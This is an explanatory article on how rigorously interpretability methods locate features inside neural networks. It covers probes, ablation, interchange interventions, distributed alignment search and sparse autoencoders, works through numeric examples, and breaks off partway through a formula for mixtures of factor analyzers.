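# How rigorous are methods for locating features in neural networks, and what does the rigour cost?

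## What does it mean to localize a feature, and what counts as causal evidence?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Much of this work is localization. An investigator picks a piece of information, such as the carry in an addition or the country a city belongs to, and tries to find which part of the network holds it and whether the network relies on that part for its answers. Anyone with the network's weights can read and overwrite every number inside it exactly, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes is impossible with a brain, an economy or the weather. But a person can learn very little from a complete list of those numbers about why the network answered as it did, so localization aims for a shorter description that is still true of the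 network.

### Hidden vectors, features and featurizers

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector or activation, for each token position. In the models researchers usually study, *d* ranges from hundreds to thousands.

A feature is a part of a hidden vector that an investigator proposes as the carrier of some information. The simplest candidate is one of the vector's *d* numbers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues call this a neuron in *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tasks, models and scores for comparing localization methods. Single neurons are often poor candidates, because a network can spread one piece of information over many of them. Investigators can instead use a featurizer, an invertible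 function $\mathcal{F}$ that re-expresses the hidden vector in *k* new coordinates. A set of features $\Pi$ is then a set of indices between 1 and *k*. The function must be invertible so that the investigator can change a coordinate and then convert the vector back to its original form for the next layer.

A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows what new coordinates can do. It takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, it stores them tilted by 20 degrees, as

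$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20° + x_2\sin 20°, \qquad y_2 = -x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°,$$

and the output unit undoes the tilt and checks whether the two values sum to 2. Suppose the network is processing (0, 1) and someone wants to change the stored $x_1$, and only that, to the value it has on the input (1, 0). Overwriting $y_1$ with its value from the second input leaves the network holding, once the output unit has undone the tilt, about (0.56, 1.20). No input produces that state, and the output stays at 0. Overwriting both numbers simply turns the run into a run on (1, 0), and the output is again 0. But if the investigator first rotates the vector back by 20 degrees, overwrites the first coordinate and rotates it forward again, the network holds (1, 1) and outputs 1, which is the right answer for that change. In a real network nobody knows the angle beforehand, and there are far more than two coordinates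 to rotate.

Localization therefore requires constructing candidate features and then selecting the ones that represent the concept in question. Sparse autoencoders construct candidates without targeting a particular concept, by rewriting hidden vectors as sums of units from a large learned dictionary. Somebody then has to work out which units, if any, match the carry. Distributed alignment search does both steps at once, because it trains a subspace for one named concept. A poor score can result from a failure in either step, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

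A complete localization claim specifies a place (layer and token position), a set of features there, and the concept they are supposed to represent. The token position can vary with the input. In a multiple-choice question, the correct option appears later in the sequence when the question is longer, so Mueller and colleagues allow claims about positions such as "the token of the correct answer".

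### What a probe shows

The cheapest evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the hidden vector. A linear probe, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where *h* is the hidden vector, the investigator fits $W_{\text{probe}}$ and $b_{\text{probe}}$ on labelled examples, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on examples held back from the fitting, an outside classifier can decode the property at that layer and position.

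A probe is supervised because somebody has to choose the property in advance and label the examples. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as inherent to the method. The labels describe only the input. The investigator never alters the hidden vector or uses the network's output, so a probe would be exactly as accurate if every later layer ignored the information the probe reads. Much confusion about probes comes from mistaking supervision for causal evidence.

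Networks encode some information that they don't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this with synthetic tasks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). Their probes scored well above chance even when the property was distributed as random noise, and they concluded that models encode properties incidentally. Accuracy also depends on the probe. According to the literature summary in *Excess Separability* (2026), a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task, which measures how much better a probe does on the real labels than the same kind of probe does on randomized ones. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present at that location in a form that isn't linearly decodable.

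Removing the decoded information gives a more direct check. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes work from 2021 by Elazar and colleagues, who erased linguistic features such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Erasing a feature that could be decoded accurately did not always have a large effect.

### What ablation and steering add

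Erasure of this kind is already an intervention. Ablation sets part of a hidden vector to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and researchers measure how the output changes as $\alpha$ grows. Activation patching overwrites part of the vector with a value recorded on another input, although some researchers use the term more broadly to include zeroing and adding noise.

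*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such an experiment supports by sorting interpretability claims into the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Its running example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a hidden vector predicts refusal, the investigator may say that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting the vector changes how often the model refuses, the investigator may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result supports calling the vector *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting it to hold up against new attacks. The claim that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal if the vector had been different is counterfactual, and needs a model of what else stays fixed in that run.

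Steering results are especially easy to overstate. A direction that reliably makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model never ordinarily uses. Showing that the model represents politeness in that direction therefore requires further evidence.

Researchers often take that step without the evidence, or at least word their papers as if they had taken it. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 185 claims with the methods behind them, and in 53.5% the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. A typical case is a patching result described with "encodes" or "the circuit". Language models annotated the claims, and humans checked some of the annotations. Coding conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues also warn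 against taking this rough measure of wording as a sign that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

Another weakness of zeroing and steering is that they can put the network into states that no real input produces. The output may then change only because the computation broke. Copying values from a second real input reduces this risk, because at least the copied part takes values that a real input produces. This is one reason Mueller and colleagues build their evaluations on such copies.

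### The interchange intervention

An ablation shows that intervening on the network had an effect. To test whether it had the expected effect, the investigator first has to specify that effect using a high-level causal model, $\mathcal{H}$, which is a small explicit algorithm for the task with a named variable for each intermediate quantity. The hypothesis pairs one of these variables, *X*, with a set of features $\Pi_X$ in the network $\mathcal{N}$.

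The test takes two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s* (the benchmark paper calls the source the "counterfactual input"). On the algorithm's side, the investigator runs $\mathcal{H}$ on the base but fixes *X* at the value it has on the source, and notes the answer. The network's side takes a little more work:

1. Run the network on the source, apply the featurizer to the hidden vector at the chosen place, and record the coordinates in $\Pi_X$.
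2. Run it on the base up to the same place, apply the featurizer, and overwrite those coordinates with the recorded ones, leaving the others alone.
3. Invert the featurizer, put the altered vector back, and let the run finish.

If both sides give the same answer, the pair counts as a success. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over a counterfactual dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs:

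$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\right]$$

Here $X(s)$ and $\Pi_X(s)$ are the values that the variable and the features take on the source, and the bracket is worth 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they do not. (The formula in *MIB* lacks the division by the size of the dataset, but the scores it reports are proportions.)

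The theory behind the score is causal abstraction. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's variables always gives the same result as the matching intervention on the algorithm. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) equates this with an IIA of 100% and treats any lower score as the degree of approximate abstraction. This leaves out part of the general definition by Geiger and colleagues, in which the degree of approximation depends on a similarity measure, a statistic such as the average, and a probability distribution over the interventions. For IIA, the counterfactual dataset fixes that distribution, so a score of 100% shows a perfect match only for the pairs in that dataset.

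Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions on the same rung of Pearl's causal ladder as ablations, even when distributed alignment search has found the features. This is because the procedure checks a pattern across many pairs of inputs and does not reconstruct what a single run would have done with everything else about it held fixed. The advantage of an interchange intervention over an ablation is that it tests a prediction, which can turn out wrong.

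### A worked case: carrying the one

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two-digit addition. Their high-level causal model is the method taught in school. It reads the tens and ones digits of both numbers, sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits sum to ten or more, adds the carry to the tens digits, and keeps the last digit of the ones sum. (The paper has "greater than 10", which would give the wrong answer for 13+27.) The base input is 17+25 and the source input is 30+47.

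| | Base: 17+25 | Source: 30+47 | Base, with the source's carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens digits | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Ones digits | 7, 5 | 0, 7 | 7, 5 |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leading part of the answer | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Last digit of the answer | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Answer | 42 | 77 | 32 |

In their illustration, the hypothesis is that two features of the hidden vector at the second number hold the carry. The investigator copies those two features from the run on 30+47 into the run on 17+25. If the network then outputs 32, the pair supports the hypothesis. An output of 42 would mean that the copied features made no difference to the answer, and 77 would suggest that they hold the whole sum. Because 32 is not the correct answer to either addition, a network is unlikely to produce it unless something like the carry was copied. One pair is limited evidence, though, and when the benchmark ran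 the test on many pairs in two real models, the scores for the carry were poor.

### Five parts of rigour

"Rigorous" can mean several things here, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

The most basic criterion is causal effect, meaning that changing the feature changes the output. Ablation, steering and interchange all provide evidence of this, but probes do not. The evidence usually establishes sufficiency, which means that a change at one place is enough to shift the behaviour. It doesn't follow that the network needs that place, because a second pathway may be able to do the same work. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing in both directions, restoring a behaviour by patching a component in and breaking it by removing the component, as a step towards showing necessity as well.

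A large effect can come from the wrong variable, so specificity needs its own test. Copying an entire hidden vector, for example, often has a large effect but doesn't isolate any variable. The benchmark tests specificity with a task on facts about cities, taken from an earlier test called RAVEL. When the investigator copies the features proposed to represent a city's country, the answer to a question about its country should change, but the answer to a question about its language should not. Half of the base prompts ask about the targeted attribute and half about another one, so the task penalizes copying everything as well as copying nothing.

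A score may not generalize beyond the inputs used to compute it, and those inputs are selected. Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the model answers the base or the source wrongly, so their IIA measures how well an algorithm describes the model's correct answers and doesn't account for its mistakes. To guard against overfitting, they keep a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects that appear in none of the public test or training data, though the task and format stay the same. Separate evidence is needed to show that a finding carries over to other wordings or to ordinary use, which causal inference calls transportability.

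How well a test can reject a false hypothesis depends mostly on which base and source inputs are paired. Take base 17+75 and source 11+71, from the benchmark's addition data. Moving the carry from source to base changes the predicted answer from 92 to 82. But 11+71 is also 82, so a method that copied the whole sum would pass as easily as one that had found the carry. Pairs like this limit side effects by holding much of the input and output fixed, but they cannot distinguish these two hypotheses. Random pairs can, but in about half of them the two carries are equal, so the algorithm predicts no change and a method that copied nothing would pass. The benchmark uses equal numbers of both kinds.

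Its multiple-choice data is designed so that two hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose the base has options A to D with the fourth correct, and the source has options K, R, T and W with the second correct. The output should be B if the copied features encode the answer's position, and R if they encode its letter. If both questions used the same letters, both hypotheses would predict B.

Uniqueness is the hardest of the five to establish. A successful test shows that these features and this algorithm together predict the outcomes, but it does not rule out other features, or another algorithm that makes the same predictions on the same pairs. Sometimes the ambiguity is geometric. If the two carry features are directions at right angles, they span a plane, and the intervention replaces the hidden vector's entire component in that plane. Rotating the two axes within the plane does not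 change the intervention, so every rotated version gets the same IIA. The result can therefore support a claim about the plane, but not about what either axis means.

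## How does distributed alignment search locate a variable?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks directly for subspaces, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts within the space of hidden vectors. The plane spanned by two carry features is an example. Investigators had been testing candidate locations one at a time and assuming that each variable occupied its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to remove both limitations. DAS finds the subspace by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce an error, and it allows one neuron to contribute to several variables.

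### The procedure

The carry in two-digit addition can serve as the example again.

1. **State a causal model.** The investigator writes down an algorithm for the task and picks one of its variables. Here the algorithm is school addition and the variable is the carry.
2. **Choose a place.** This means one layer and one token position, plus the number of dimensions *k* that the subspace will have.
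3. **Build pairs.** Each training example holds a base input, a source input and the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap, such as 32 for the base 17+25 and the source 30+47.
4. **Initialize the subspace.** The program starts from *k* random directions, each of length one and all at right angles to each other (an orthonormal set).
5. **Swap.** The program performs an interchange intervention on the coordinates along the *k* directions.
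6. **Train.** Gradient descent turns the directions a little so that the network gives more probability to 32, and repeats this over many pairs.
7. **Test.** The investigator measures the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs held back from training.

Training changes only the directions. If gradient descent could also adjust the network's weights, a good score might mean the training had built the carry into the network. Researchers sometimes do this on purpose, with an objective called interchange intervention training, but then the causal model describes the retrained network, not the original.

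The hypothesis in the first step can be as small as one yes-or-no variable. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studies sentences in which a word such as "what" stands in for a missing object later on. Its variable is whether such a word is present, and it checks whether copying one learned direction shifts the model's next-word prediction. The variables can also come from a different kind of analysis, as in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which uses DAS to check whether cues proposed in that analysis exist inside the models and affect their answers.

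The second step is usually repeated at different places in the network, since nobody knows the right one beforehand. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of sentence structures that block certain questions, trained DAS at every layer and position in its sentences. It also repeated each run with five random seeds, because gradient descent can settle on a poor subspace when it starts from an unlucky one.

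### The swap in two dimensions

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden vectors from the base and source runs, and let *U* be a matrix whose *k* columns are the learned directions. The network continues the base run from

$$h' = h_b + U U^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

Multiplying by $U^{\top}$ gives the difference between the two vectors along each of the $k$ learned directions, and multiplying by $U$ turns those $k$ numbers back into a vector that the program can add to the base.

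Suppose the hidden vector has two numbers and *U* is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The base vector is (1, 2) and the source vector is (4, 3). Along the learned direction, the base has the coordinate 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the source has 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The intervention has to add the difference, 2.6, along that direction:

$$h' = (1, 2) + 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.56, 4.08).$$

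The direction perpendicular to the learned one is (−0.8, 0.6). The base's coordinate along it is −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, and the new vector's is −2.048 + 2.448 = 0.4. So the base keeps its component outside the learned direction, even though both of its numbers have changed.

Other directions would have given other results from the same pair. The direction (1, 0) gives (4, 2), which is an ordinary copy of the first neuron, and (0, 1) gives (1, 3). Every possible result lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the base vector to the source vector. DAS has to find one direction that gives a useful result for all the pairs. Combining vectors also risks producing a vector that no real input would produce, even though both of its parts come from real inputs. The 4.08 in the example, for instance, is larger than the second number in either of the original vectors.

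The training objective, in the notation used for IIA above, is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\left(\mathcal{N}_{h \leftarrow h'}(b),\; \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\right),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the predicted answer. IIA itself only counts hits and misses and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The cross-entropy changes smoothly as the directions turn.

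Geiger and colleagues trained a full *d* × *d* rotation of the hidden vector and swapped the first *k* coordinates of the rotated vector. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the rotation has 16.8 million parameters. In *RAVEL*, the paper behind the test on facts about cities, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) learned only the *k* directions that the formula uses, so a one-dimensional subspace takes 4,096 parameters. If the hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own subspace at right angles to the others, and each can take its value from a different source input.

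### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on two tasks with obvious algorithms. In the equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The researchers trained a small three-layer network until it made no mistakes. The network could be working out whether each pair matches and then comparing the two results, which is the natural guess. It could also be computing only the left pair's relation as a separate step, or carrying the identity of the first object forward and making all the comparisons at the end. The answers alone cannot distinguish these three causal models.

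DAS separated them, at least partly. In the first layer, the model with both relations reached an IIA of 100%, and the one with only the left relation reached 99%. The model that tracks the first object's identity did not exceed 55% in any layer, and guessing would give about 50%. Looking beyond individual neurons also helped a lot. When Geiger and colleagues replaced the learned rotation for the two relations with the nearest assignment of whole neurons, the best IIA was 73%.

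These figures are the best of three random seeds, and Geiger and colleagues computed them on the pairs used for training. Results for unseen pairs appear only as curves in an appendix. In the network that scored 100%, each relation took up 8 of the layer's 16 dimensions, so together they filled it. The result therefore shows that the layer splits cleanly into two halves that carry the two relations, but not that either relation occupies a small part of it. With 2 dimensions for each relation, the score was 97%.

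The second task was entailment between sentences, in a version of the language model BERT with 768-number hidden vectors. The two sentences in each example differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation: people who are not playing sitars may still be playing instruments. The causal model therefore has two variables, one for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether the sentence contains a negation. In layer 9, DAS again found a perfect match, with 256 dimensions for each variable. No assignment to whole neurons derived from the learned rotations scored above 51%. (A third comparison, a direct search over groups of neurons, is hard to use, because the paper prints the same nine scores for it in both tasks. This looks like a copying error.)

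Geiger and colleagues checked whether the subspace found in layer 9 holds the entailment relation itself by running DAS a second time inside it. They froze the first rotation and trained another on top of it, this time looking for the identity of a single word. This search reached an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. The perfect score on the first test didn't rule this out, because copying "taxi" and "car" together also copies the fact that one entails the other. In the equality subspace, a search for the identity of the first object scored 51% at best, no better than guessing, which supports the claim that the small network had computed the relation itself.

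So the 100% in the entailment experiment correctly measured the effect of the intervention but was misleading about what the subspace contains. Only testing a second hypothesis, about a more detailed causal model, revealed this.

### Learning the size of the subspace

In standard DAS, the investigator chooses *k*, the size of the subspace. A hidden vector with 1,024 numbers allows 1,024 possible sizes, so an investigator who tries only a few may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method and gives the manual search over *k* as the drawback of standard DAS.

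Boundless DAS rotates the whole hidden vector and gives each variable a block of consecutive coordinates between two movable boundaries, $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$. Whether a coordinate falls inside a block is a yes-or-no matter, which gradient descent cannot adjust gradually. During training, the method therefore swaps coordinate *i* only in the proportion

$$m_i = \sigma\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

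where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how blurred the boundaries are. Take a block that runs from 0 to 300. With $\beta$ = 50, the value at which Wu and colleagues start, the intervention swaps coordinate 150 at 91% strength and coordinate 400, well outside the block, still at 12%. By the end of training $\beta$ is 0.1, and the boundary is so sharp that coordinate 299 is almost entirely in and 301 almost entirely out. For the final test they round every proportion to 0 or 1. In the runs that found something, each variable needed 5–10% of the available dimensions.

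### Four explanations of a price check

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between two given amounts, and otherwise no. Alpaca got 85% of these right. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary:** one variable records whether the price is above the lower limit.
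- **Left and right boundary:** a second variable records whether the price is below the upper limit.
- **Mid-point distance:** the algorithm computes the middle of the range and checks how far away the price is.
- **Bracket identity:** a single variable holds the range itself.

One pair of inputs from the paper shows how to tell these apart. The base has the range $2.50 to $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the source has the range $3.50 to $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The right answer to both is no, because the base price is too low and the source price is too high. If the base takes from the source the fact that the price is above the lower limit, the left-boundary model predicts a yes, because the base price is already below its upper limit. Copying nothing, or copying the source's entire state, would give no. Copying the mid-point or the range would also give no, because $1.50 is still too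 low.

Pairs like this one give DAS its strongest evidence, because the investigator predicts the yes in advance and neither original run produces it, just as neither produced the 32 in the addition example. If a subspace passes on many such pairs, the result is hard to explain unless the subspace carries something very close to the variable. The evidence is stronger when more of the pairs have this property and when the test pairs were not used in training.

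| Causal model | Prediction for the pair above | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Yes | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Yes, if the lower-limit check is copied | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | No | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | No | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues accepted the two boundary models and rejected the others. Alpaca's own mistakes limit how high IIA can go, so they compared the scores with its 85% accuracy. Both boundary models' scores reached that level. (A score can exceed the accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a run that was heading for a wrong answer.) The other two models scored only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation. Wu and colleagues also found that the boundary models' high scores clustered in a few layers and positions, especially around layer 10 shortly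 after the price and at the last token before the answer, while the rejected models had middling scores at every position.

The rejection applies only to the locations where Wu and colleagues trained, which were seven of the 32 layers and, apart from one control position just before the price, only tokens from the price onwards. Alpaca may well represent the range at the tokens where the prompt states it. The study also can't show that Alpaca uses one of the two accepted models instead of the other, because the second adds a variable to the first.

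They then tested whether the subspaces carried over to new prompts without further training. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. The best score for the two-boundary model was 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences, such as one about koalas taking naps, were placed before the prompt and when the model had to answer "True" or "False". These tests matter because a search over 16.8 million parameters can find accidental structure, even in an untrained network. A subspace that worked by accident on one set of prompts would be unlikely to work on another.

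A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. As Wu and colleagues point out, the network might represent the variable in a non-linear way that no rotation can isolate. Or the right causal model might be one that nobody thought of.

### Isolating one attribute from the others

Plain DAS is trained to produce the intended change, and its objective doesn't penalise side effects unless they appear in the training pairs. When Huang and colleagues used DAS on facts about cities in Llama2-7B, copying the subspace it had found for a city's continent also changed the model's answer about the city's time zone 62% of the time.

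Multi-task DAS, which they introduced as a remedy, brings the specificity test into the training by adding examples on which the answer should stay the same. With a base about Paris, a source about Tokyo and the continent as the target, the expected answer to a question about the continent becomes Asia, while the answer to one about the local language remains French. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A' \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A'),$$

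where the first term penalizes failures to change the targeted attribute *A*, and the second averages the penalties for disturbing each of the *n* other attributes. This raised the combined score for changing the right attribute and leaving the others alone by 3.6 points on unseen entities and by 8.3 points on unseen prompts.

All five supervised methods in the study still had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Because all five struggled with the same pairs, Huang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may reflect how the model stores this information. This is plausible, since a country largely determines its language. But all five methods worked on the hidden vector at one token, the last of the city's name, and the attributes might be easier to separate elsewhere.

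### Searching over token positions

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token by training a second network. This network takes a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and the hidden vectors from both runs. It outputs a subspace and a matching between tokens in the source and tokens in the base. If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "I love Paris", HyperDAS might match "Paris" with "nna", the last piece of "Vienna". Copying the values in the country subspace from "Paris" to "nna" should make the model continue with "France".

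The subspace comes from reflecting a learned starting subspace in a mirror. For each concept, HyperDAS computes a vector *v* and applies the Householder transformation

$$H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v},$$

which flips the component along *v* and leaves the rest alone. A reflection preserves lengths and right angles, so the new directions are still orthonormal, and one trained system can supply a different subspace for each concept.

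This freedom makes it easier to get the right answers without finding a country subspace. If HyperDAS had access to the attribute the base prompt asks about, it could intervene only when that attribute matched the target. Sun and colleagues therefore withhold that part of the prompt from HyperDAS. They also add a penalty for blending many tokens together and force a one-to-one matching at test time. Three versions with different penalty weights all scored about 94% when blending was allowed, but the versions with no penalty and with too large a penalty failed once the matching had to be one-to-one.

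HyperDAS scored higher than multi-task DAS on facts of this kind, but used about 2.4 times the training compute. It selected more than one token 53% of the time, which suggests that the usual practice of examining only the last token of a name misses information. Investigators still have to search over layers, because each trained system works within a single layer that they choose.

### Syntax in fifteen languages

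Linguists now use DAS routinely in research. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026), Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues asked whether a model handles the same grammatical pattern in the same way in different languages. They studied number agreement between subject and verb, gender agreement of pronouns, and questions with a missing object, in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

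For number agreement in English, the base might be "The man near the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The source might be "The men near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". At each layer and position, Boguraev and colleagues trained a single direction for 100 steps, with four examples per step, and tested it on 100 unseen pairs. They scored it by how far the swap shifted probability from the base's word to the source's. These scores can't be compared with the IIA figures above, which measure how often the output is correct.

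These pairs are less demanding than the price pairs because the predicted word is always the one that follows the source, so copying the whole hidden vector could also pass. Restricting the intervention to one direction helps, but most of the evidence comes from a further test. Boguraev and colleagues then took a direction trained on one language and used it, unchanged, in the others, where it kept a good part of its effect. The effect was significantly larger than on either of two controls, one with unrelated words as the expected outputs and one with a different grammatical construction. It was also larger between languages with more similar grammar, and this held at all nine sentence positions they analysed.

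Boguraev and colleagues tested whether the directions encode grammar or just translations of particular words by replacing the expected outputs with new words that mark the same distinction. The directions still carried over, which suggests that they encode more than translations. The researchers could not run this check for pronoun gender because they lacked suitable words in enough languages. They also cannot say which kind of similarity drives the transfer, because languages with similar grammar tend to share vocabulary and tokens too.

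Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the models reuse abstract syntactic mechanisms across languages. The swaps directly show only that a direction which controls number in one language also affects it in another. They acknowledge that DAS does not reveal the complete mechanism, and give the example of Arabic, which has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. An English number direction might work less well in Arabic, but a drop in the score would not by itself show that the model has a third category.

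## What do unsupervised methods find, and what causal evidence do they give?

Investigators can use DAS to look only for a variable that somebody has already named. Unsupervised methods need only a large collection of hidden vectors, usually recorded while the network processes ordinary text. They split each vector into parts by a general rule that stays the same whatever the investigator wants to find.

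### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the hidden vectors vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the previous ones, until it has as many directions as the vector has numbers. Using all these directions rotates the hidden vector, so PCA is an invertible featurizer.

Suppose four inputs produce the hidden vectors (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), and the network reads the carry from the sign of the second number. The first principal component is the direction (1, 0), which accounts for 25 of the 26 units of variance but is unrelated to the carry. PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, whatever the cause, so keeping only the top component would discard the carry.

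### Sparse autoencoders

PCA finds at most as many directions as the hidden vector has numbers, and they must all be perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than that by using directions that overlap. This can work if only a few features are present at a time.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their SAE has an encoder, which turns the hidden vector *h* into a list of strengths *c*, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate hidden vector:

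$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Each row $f_i$ of the matrix *M* is the direction of one unit and has length one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit is either off or active with some positive strength. (Many later SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder.) Training adjusts *M* and the biases *b* to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1,$$

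where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the investigator chooses.

For example, the hidden vector might be (3, 4) and the dictionary might have three units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the vector by *M* gives 3, 4 and 5. With biases of −3, −4 and −0.5, the encoder outputs the strengths (0, 0, 4.5), and the decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The table compares this result with two exact reconstructions, using $\alpha$ = 1.

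| Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The loss is lower with one active unit than with two, and lower still when that unit is slightly too weak. Training therefore increases sparsity but leaves some reconstruction error, so an SAE is not a truly invertible featurizer. To account for this, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark adds the base input's reconstruction error, here (0.3, 0.4), back in after every intervention. Intervening on the units cannot change any information in that error.

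Training does not label the units, so Cunningham and colleagues labelled them by automated interpretation. A language model reads passages in which a unit is active, writes a description of the unit, and then uses the description to predict the unit's activity in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. The first five units in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One of the better descriptions, which scored 0.55, was the letter W and words beginning with it.

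A low loss doesn't guarantee that the SAE has recovered the features that produced the vectors. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each vector from about 20 of them, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, all four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The best recovered 43%. It was a TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty and instead keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each vector. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent, as one would expect, since a rare feature contributes little to the average error in the loss.

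### Regions in place of directions

PCA and SAEs both use one set of directions for the whole space of hidden vectors. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, assume that the vectors fall into regions, each with a few directions of variation of its own. They fit a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that nobody, to their knowledge, had applied to language models. In this model, a hidden vector from region *k* has the form

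$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, *z* contains the position along each direction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If *z* and the noise follow normal distributions, the whole mixture assigns a vector the probability density

$$p(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\left(h \mid \mu_k,\; W_k W_k^{\top} + \Psi\right),$$

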